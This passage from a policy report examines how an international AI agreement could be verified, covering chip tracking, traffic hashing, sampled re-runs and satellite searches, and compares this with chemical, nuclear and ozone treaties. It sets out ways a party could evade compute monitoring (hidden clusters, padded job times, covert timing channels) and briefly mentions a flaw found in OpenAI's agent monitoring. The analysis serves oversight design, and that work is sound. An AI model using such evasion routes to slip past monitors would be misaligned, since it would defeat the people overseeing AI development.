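| Confirm their number and place | The declared chips exist and stay where they should | The layout and equipment of a site | Limited visits, or remote checks that show only a rough location | Visits do; secure remote checks mostly do not |
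| Record what they run | The company cannot change its account later | Models, training data and customers' messages | Inspectors receive coded fingerprints of the data | Partly, in prototypes |
| Re-run a sample | The records are true | The same data, now in readable form | Sealed computers on the site release only a verdict | Not yet at full scale |
| Search for undeclared sites | No large cluster is missing from the register | Military sites, and how intelligence agencies found them | Satellites see only the outside; agencies can keep their methods private | For large, undisguised sites |

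Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence for these steps: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one could eventually verify compliance alone, but they would combine several because each has weaknesses that the others can compensate for.

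### Declaring and counting the chips

A declaration commits a company or government to a figure. If inspectors find chips missing from the register, the omission is itself a violation, so they don't have to work out what the chips were for.

Manufacturers' records offer an independent check because chip production is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC dominates the packaging of those chips. An inspectorate could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of factories.

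It is harder to account for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced most frontier AI chips to an owner, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million chips without a known owner. Some chips may also be escaping today's looser controls. In November 2026 President Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, his third such order of the year, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*

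Inspectors could confirm a declaration by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use. But visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them. Continuous monitoring has precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA increasingly supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance, and that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

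A remote check would not require foreign inspectors to enter the building. The chip replies to servers in known places, and the time its replies take limits how far away it can be. The method reveals only the chip's general location, but it relies on a secret key stored in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so the method probably needs more secure chips than most now in use. A video tour in which an auditor directs the camera needs no new chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such tours as relatively established but relatively invasive.

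### Recording what the chips do

An inspector who could read everything a data centre processed might see private messages or steal a model. Many designs therefore give inspectors only hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing the data changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash. A company that hands over the hash of a record commits itself to that record without revealing it.

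*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world, hash the traffic in both directions and send the hashes to inspectors. The company would keep the original data, but inspectors could later pick any hash and demand the matching data for a confidential check.

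The company may fear that such a device leaks secrets, so a glass splitter would send the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The inspectors may fear that the company will smuggle out the results of a hidden job in ordinary traffic, so the device would rewrite the timing and technical labels that could carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. If guards made sure that the building had no other connection, the device would make it hard to get a forbidden job's results out unrecorded, though it would not directly stop the job from running.

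A simpler method measures how much data the machines exchange without reading any of it. Machines that train a model together constantly send each other updates, whereas machines that answer users' questions can work almost independently. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on two machines with two chips each. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second when they answered questions. A cap of 1 megabyte a second was therefore enough to make training impractically slow. Among the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the cap, at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap and would need an exception.

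Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method designed to communicate less. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of traffic still stood out. However, the measuring software ran on machines that the monitored company would control, so the company could falsify the readings. The researchers also did not test reinforcement learning, which mostly resembles answering questions and involves comparatively little conventional training. This is a serious gap because frontier developers use reinforcement learning heavily.

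In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that coarse measures, such as a model's total training operations or the share of compute spent on training, can prevent secret development. Cankaya wants records detailed enough to identify every computation. Inspectors could then check compliance with many more rules, but companies would have to install more equipment and trust that it wouldn't leak their secrets.

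### Re-running a sample

Hashes show that a company has not changed its records since hashing them. To check whether the records are true, inspectors would choose some at random and repeat the computations they describe. If a company declares that its chips answered certain questions with an approved model, running that model on the same questions should produce the same answers.

If a company falsifies a share p of its records and re-running a false record always exposes it, then n checks catch the company with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Three hundred checks have about a 95% chance of catching a company that falsifies 1% of its records, and 3,000 have the same chance if it falsifies 0.1%. Cankaya points out that these numbers do not depend on how much compute the inspectors monitor.

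That holds when the share of false records is fixed, but a forbidden run of a given size is a smaller share of a larger total. A run of 10^26 operations uses about 8% of the yearly capacity of 100,000 chips and 0.8% of that of a million. If each record covers the same amount of computing, inspectors need 37 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the run among 100,000 chips and about 380 among a million, which still seems manageable.

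The re-runs are harder because chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them, so the same job can give slightly different answers. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce the arithmetic exactly if the company records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the job and how many requests it processed together. The demonstration so far uses a small model.

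A company could also exaggerate how long its permitted jobs took and use the spare time for something else. If a tenth of the hours it declared for the 100,000-chip data centre were padding, it would have enough computing time for a forbidden run, even though every re-run matched. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how fast each job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

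To re-run a job, someone has to process the company's data in readable form. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also includes such a data centre in a scheme it presents as workable, along with special verification hardware at the inspected sites.

Cankaya would avoid shared hardware because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip so well that it is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

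In Cankaya's design, a sealed room inside the data centre would hold three small sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the company's side, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and the room would release a verdict only if they agreed. Each side would need to trust only its own computers, and the data would never leave the building. The inspectors' computers could still be rigged to leak a little information by disagreeing, one bit each time, so the two sides would have to limit the number of unexplained faults.

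A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary, because it proves mathematically that a computation was correct without showing the data. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one chip could do 300 checks in less than three days, but frontier models are much larger.

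Honest companies will also fail some checks because of software bugs or faulty computer memory. If this happens once in every 10,000 checks, an audit with 3,000 checks has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and twenty such audits would produce about six false alarms. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but if they always accepted a technical excuse, cheats would use one. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating mismatches that reliably determines whether each came from error or cheating. That procedure does not exist yet, and a treaty body would still have to decide how to act on its findings.

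### Which hidden clusters matter

Re-running records does not help inspectors find data centres they do not know about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the same proposal, Cankaya calls this a very important problem but considers the solutions more political than technical.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what it could train. The table again assumes 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% use. The earlier calculations for the MIRI draft gave shorter times because they assumed that a chip did 2.5 times as much useful work.

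| Size of training run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations (about the size of today's leading models) | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

If the danger begins at 10^26 operations, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could reach it in a month and one of 10,000 within a year. A cluster of 1,000 would take eight years, and its model would probably be obsolete before it was finished. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on sites with about 10,000 chips or more.

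Koopmanschap and Barten think they could find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody disguised them. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts, and the cooling towers it needs look out of place on a small building. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily day and night.

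Disguise makes detection less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues are more confident that intelligence services could find clusters of around 10,000 chips. Neither group has much public evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for undisguised sites comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may have better, undisclosed methods.

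This uncertainty is a good reason to track chips instead of looking only for buildings. Scher and Thiergart favour that approach partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. It would also narrow the search, because inspectors who tracked every new chip would only have to look for those that existed when the agreement began.

Better algorithms make hidden sites harder to find each year. Today a hidden site would need about 16,000 chips to complete 10^26 operations in six months. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model in the same time would fall below 10,000 after about five months, then to 5,400 after one year, 1,800 after two and 600 after three. The estimate may be wrong, but even if progress were half as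 fast, satellites would not be enough for long.

A stricter legal limit does not solve this problem. About 160 chips running for six months could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations, and satellites are unlikely to find a site that small. The safety margin from such a low limit would also shrink as algorithms improved.

### What chips do not reveal

Inspectors who count chips miss many research ideas. A researcher may need very few chips to find a cheaper way to train models, and can pass it on in a conversation. Small models may need too little compute for inspectors to monitor, especially if they build on larger ones. Openly released models can also run on computers outside the register.

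People can also use an approved model for forbidden work. To someone counting chips or traffic, a model helping to plan a cyberattack looks much like one writing ordinary software. Cankaya considers covert misuse of approved models the hardest violation to detect, and suggests having software examine the sampled conversations in the sealed room. The software would have to identify the purpose of each conversation, and people could try to deceive it.

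Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If ten conversations in a billion help someone make a weapon, 3,000 random checks have a 0.003% chance of including any of them. A forbidden training run takes up much more of a data centre's time, so random checks can find it much more easily.

Most current shared rules concern tests before release, and hardware can help verify part of this testing. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that would run only code approved by both the regulator and the company. The regulator could use it to test a model without seeing the weights, then compare hashes to confirm that the company later served the same model to its customers. Matching hashes would not show that the test itself was good. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this method to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an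 attack by a well-resourced state.

### What people can add

Employees know things that chips don't record, such as which test a manager cancelled and why. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew of a hidden project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be about 10% for a project known to 10 people and 63% for one known to 100.

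This calculation treats employees as independent, but the same threat from a government could silence all of them. Smaller sites also have fewer staff, so whistleblowers become less useful at about the same site size as satellites do. Baker and colleagues suggest programmes that let staff report certain violations confidentially to inspectors without publishing secrets, and discuss how to protect these staff from their own governments.

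Inspectors on a site can notice a locked room or an unlisted delivery, and they can interview engineers separately to see whether their accounts agree. Embedded evaluators can learn more, because they can read internal documents and ask how a decision was made. METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents this way. But evaluators need the company's permission, and a government would not admit them to a secret laboratory.

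Human and technical evidence work best together. If an employee reported that an undeclared job ran on a certain night, inspectors could demand the data behind that night's hashes instead of choosing records at random. Three methods that each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation would have an 88% chance together if they failed independently. The real figure could be much lower, because a state that controlled the guards, the power company and the employees might defeat several methods at once.

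### How the burden grows

The number of developers affects some of these checks less than it affects informal cooperation. An inspectorate that tracks new chips watches the same few factories whether five companies buy the chips or five hundred. It would assign on-site inspectors to data centres, and several developers may rent space in the same one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount. If covering each one day and night took ten inspectors, the total would be about 3,000 to 13,000 people.

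Inspectors would have far more work if they also had to monitor smaller data centres. The same study estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres used more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Assigning ten inspectors to each would take 100,000 to 300,000 people. Many of these sites contain no AI chips, but someone would have to find out which ones do.

More developers still mean more models to test and more false alarms to investigate. Developers can also pool the compute that inspectors fail to explain. Suppose twenty companies with 100,000 chips each leave 4% of their chip-hours unexplained. No company alone would have enough unexplained compute for a forbidden run of 10^26 operations, but together they would have enough for ten. If a government could order its companies to combine these hours, inspectors would have to add up the accounts for the whole country and get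 the unexplained share below about 0.4% to rule out a forbidden run.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 100,000 chips cost $3.1 billion, so the limits would be $310 million and $31 million. The operator of a large data centre could probably afford either amount, but the same measures might cost much more per chip at a small one.

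### What would show that it works

Researchers disagree about how close these methods are to use. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. But they also say most of the methods they survey need years of research. Baker and colleagues think cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, while interviews and whistleblowers could provide some assurance sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that the highest level of auditing, which is meant to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

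Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared chips, because inspectors who cannot tell what the chips are doing could always switch them off. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of agreement inspectors would have to verify. Confirming that a known data centre has no power is much easier than confirming that one serving millions of customers is not also training a forbidden model, so a halt could begin with simpler tools than a treaty that allows supervised development.

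The hardware trials published by late 2026 include several early prototypes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype network taps, which copy traffic for inspection, and that Amodo has tested limits on bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own four-chip experiment shows that the basic idea works, but it is little evidence of how well it would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner is determined to cheat.

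A pilot in a working data centre would be more informative. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends starting with a data centre that only serves existing models, which is simpler to monitor than one that trains them. The operators should publish how much the monitoring equipment slowed their work, how often honest records failed a check and what share of chip-hours remained unexplained. If that share stayed above 8% at a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors could not rule out a hidden training run of 10^26 operations.

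Independent attackers, helped by some of the staff, should then try to run an undeclared job and get the result out. To test the search for hidden sites, governments could ask analysts to find existing clusters of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips whose locations are not public. Some sites should be disguised, and the analysts should also examine many buildings that contain no such cluster, so that the trial measures false alarms as well as missed sites.

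*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that governments use checks on exported chips to try out methods for a wider agreement. The United States and China could also start with a test that is less sensitive than an inspection. Each country could run and record the same job with an openly released model on its own chips, then let the other try to reproduce the results. Both would learn how often a check fails even when the records are honest, without revealing a secret model. In November their officials planned to discuss sharing ways to test advanced models, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

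## How self-regulation and inspection have worked in other fields

No country has inspected a rival's AI data centres, so the best evidence on self-regulation and inspection comes from fields that have tried them for decades. After a disaster in each industry, American chemical companies set out to police themselves with almost no penalties, while nuclear companies did so with a powerful regulator behind them. Treaties on weapons and the ozone layer show what inspectors can find and what governments do with their findings.

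### Responsible Care: rules without penalties

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

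*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the ten principles and six codes of practice of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. The codes told companies which procedures and specialists to have, but set no limits on pollution. One asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in theory achieve by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The industry association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but had not expelled any by the time of the study.

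To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that 100 pounds of the most dangerous chemical counted as much as 500,000 pounds of the mildest. They estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored every factory by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

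The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, but this test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

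The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The study did not measure the programme's other aims, such as preventing accidents.

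King and Lenox had expected that, in a scheme without penalties, bad companies might join to hide among good ones and members might complete the paperwork without changing what they do. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, in which a company benefits from a reputation that others pay for. A trade body can also protect its members more easily by improving their public image than by making them cleaner. Developers could use the White House Accord in the same way, since nobody has to publish its audits.

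Responsible Care spread quickly despite this evidence. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The US industry later tightened the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the study, which said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders now verified a mandatory security programme. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King came to believe that effective schemes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use outside checkers.

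### INPO: self-regulation with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to describe the industry's very poor safety practices before the accident and how INPO helped change them. The industry's roughly 55 utilities were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all.

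INPO usually inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other plants, and grades what they find. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose business it endangers. Blandford and May's *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* credits much of INPO's success to its work with operators, managers and executives in the same company. INPO's first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record.

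Poor grades also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the official regulator, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor operator to contribute to the compensation if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance.

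The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's oversight with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Because the commission could impose the harshest penalty, the operators did not have to organise a boycott of a failing plant, which antitrust law might have forbidden.

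It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules after the accident. INPO could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

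The two schemes also differed in ways other than penalties. King and Lenox point out that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care and that regulation limited competition among INPO's members. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territory, so one that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless rival. The comparison supports combining self-regulation with outside enforcement, but it cannot show that penalties alone would have made Responsible Care succeed.

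### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has nearly 190 members but no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union could veto any Council action against itself.

The Soviet government joined the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The following year the United States said it suspected a breach of the treaty, but it had no right to visit the site, and some Western scientists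 found the Soviet explanation plausible.

The best early evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Nobody punished Russia, though the United States and Britain pressed its leaders in private and agreed with them on mutual visits. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

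Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later drafted an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection had some merit, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can use much of the same equipment to grow them for weapons. But if a protocol had been in force in 1979, inspectors could have gone to Sverdlovsk, taken samples and interviewed doctors, which would have made the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the anthrax outbreak harder to defend.

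### Chemical weapons: inspectors and undeclared stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the entire stock that eight members declared. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline. Other members tolerated the delay, probably because inspectors could see that the work was continuing.

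Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. That August, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found gaps in the declaration of its chemical weapons programme. In April 2017, Syrian forces used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and killed more than 80 people. They also repeatedly used chlorine, which states may keep for lawful purposes such as treating water.

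A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, but Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017. Russia had no veto in the OPCW, and members outvoted it in 2018 to give the organisation the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States also bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, the second time with Britain and France, without Security Council approval. Syria kept the undeclared part of its programme throughout. Inspectors gained much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

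In almost 30 years, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used the treaty's strongest power, the right to request a challenge inspection of another member. A government that requests one may have to reveal secret intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. It may also expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return. MIRI's draft AI treaty would make challenge inspections harder to approve, which might further discourage governments from requesting them.

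Inspectors clearly achieved more under this convention than mutual trust could under the biological one. They were most effective where a state had decided to disarm and wanted others to know it, but a state that wanted to keep some of its weapons could declare only the rest.

### The nuclear inspectors in Iraq and North Korea

Until 1991 the IAEA's inspectors mostly visited sites that members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had declared. In Iraq they regularly checked reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre, while scientists in other buildings there worked secretly on a method of enriching uranium for a bomb. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council forced it to admit them to undeclared sites.

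Export controls had failed too. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that Iraq had bought technology from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such sales.

North Korea was the first test of a more suspicious approach. In 1992 its government told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and the mixture of isotopes suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite images showed two sites that might contain waste from any undeclared separation. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to them. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it suspended the withdrawal in June.

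The International Atomic Energy Agency had caught North Korea in a false declaration, but its board could only report the breach to the UN Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the council only asked North Korea to cooperate. An attack on the nuclear site could have led to a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. The United States negotiated instead, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

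That agreement collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, too late to prevent a bomb. Detection still had some value, because the freeze that followed kept North Korea from separating more plutonium for about eight years. This gave other governments time, but they did not agree on what to do when the freeze ended.

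The agency gained new powers because of these failures. In the early 1990s its board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and inspectors also began testing dust and soil for traces of nuclear material. Since 1997 states have been able to accept an Additional Protocol, under which they declare much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state can still refuse it, and states that are hiding nuclear activities have the most reason to refuse.

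Pressure from an ally has sometimes worked better than a report to the Security Council. Chayes and Chayes note that in the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon plans to build plants that could have separated plutonium. Both depended on American protection, so they could not easily ignore the demand. North Korea depended on China, which was unwilling to press it as hard.

### The Montreal Protocol

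The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. It first required members to halve their use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them entirely by 2000, with more time for developing countries. Members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later could not export to them either, so a country that refused to join would lose both suppliers and customers. Members also set up a fund to help developing countries pay to switch to other chemicals.

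Every country eventually joined. The threat of losing trade probably helped, as did the money and the arrival of affordable substitutes, but nobody can neatly separate their effects.

The treaty faced its hardest test over CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam and could not legally produce after 2010. In 2018 scientists found that emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 25% above the 2002 to 2012 average, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* by NOAA, the American agency whose monitoring network detected the rise. Using data from stations in South Korea and Japan, other scientists traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that evidence also emerged in 2018 of 18 Chinese companies using the gas in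 foam.

Other members called for immediate action, and China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement. Global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes a year, 10,000 less than in 2014 to 2017. No one had to impose trade sanctions on China, because its government could punish the companies under its own laws and had little reason to protect them.

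This succeeded, but slowly. Emissions had begun to rise about five years before scientists announced the discovery. NOAA reports an estimate that manufacturers may have put between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 into products by 2020, some of which will leak out later. The University of Bristol says that emissions from eastern China could not account for the whole global total, and that members were expanding the monitoring network to find other sources.

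### What high compliance shows

Chayes and Chayes would expect the Chinese response. They argue that states usually comply with treaties because they helped write them, because their officials are used to following rules, and because deciding each time whether to comply takes effort. Some violations are deliberate, but they think most apparent violations have other causes. A treaty may be unclear, a government may lack the money or skill to carry it out, or the necessary changes may take time.

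Some violations of the Montreal Protocol called for help instead of punishment. Four years after the treaty was agreed, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts found that they lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data, a problem that fines would not have solved.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can survive some violations, just as a speed limit can be useful when most drivers exceed it slightly. The Soviet Union's missile defence treaty with the United States allowed it to build certain radars only at the edge of its territory, but in the 1980s it built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to remove the radar.

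Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that most states comply with most treaties but think this proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare states to a school orchestra that gives up most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it is playing easier music. They therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

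A model of a trade agreement shows why deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. If one cheats, the other temporarily suspends the agreement. When states value the next period's gains at 95% of the current period's, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Larger cuts require longer suspensions, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on cuts of more than about 37%.

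Downs and colleagues find a similar pattern in history. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement of the 1970s, would have let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, so they had little need to cheat. In trade, governments strengthened the penalties as they made the rules more demanding. Under the old trade system, members authorised retaliation only once, because the accused state could block it. Since 1995, World Trade Organization rules have provided for authorisation unless every member objects.

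Some violations are hard to blame on confusion or lack of money. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited certain aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed nearly 36,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than its government had announced. The Soviet anthrax programme, North Korea's false declaration and Syria's hidden weapons were deliberate too, and technical help would not have prevented them.

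The main disagreement about the Montreal Protocol is over how much it required beyond what polluters would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that polluters were already willing to make the first cuts in CFCs. This may be true of the original target, but members later moved to a complete ban. Companies may also have cut early because they expected a treaty, in which case it affected them before anyone signed it. The factories that used CFC-11 illegally evidently thought cheating worthwhile, so the ban did require something they would not have done otherwise.

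More data would not easily settle the dispute. Simmons, reviewing later research on treaties, explains that governments do not sign them at random, so it is hard to separate a treaty's effect from its members' reasons for joining. Statistical methods can help, but all involve compromises. A treaty can also fail even when everyone obeys it. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept within its quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

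AI developers resemble the examples used by both sides. Frontier companies have plenty of money and technical staff, so they can rarely claim they could not afford a test. But nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers, and the rules are often vague, so an apparent violation may be an honest disagreement. Clearer rules and help with testing would reduce such cases. A company that released a model it knew was dangerous to beat a rival would be much more like the shipbuilders of the 1920s.

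The argument about depth also suggests judging AI companies by their costliest promises, such as the Seoul commitment to halt a dangerous model.

### How AI differs from these cases

| Case | Number of actors | Who detected violations | Who punished | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 130 companies in 1990, 160 in 1996 | Companies graded themselves; researchers used public emissions data | Nobody; no expulsions by the time of the study | Members improved no faster than non-members |
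| INPO | About 55 utilities at first | Inspectors, including staff from other plants | Other executives, insurers and the regulator | Safety improved greatly, though INPO's share of the credit is uncertain |
| Biological weapons | Nearly 190 states | Intelligence agencies and a defector | Nobody | A secret Soviet programme continued for years |
| Chemical weapons | 193 states, eight with declared stocks | International inspectors | OPCW members suspended Syria's vote; three states bombed it | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria hid and used others |
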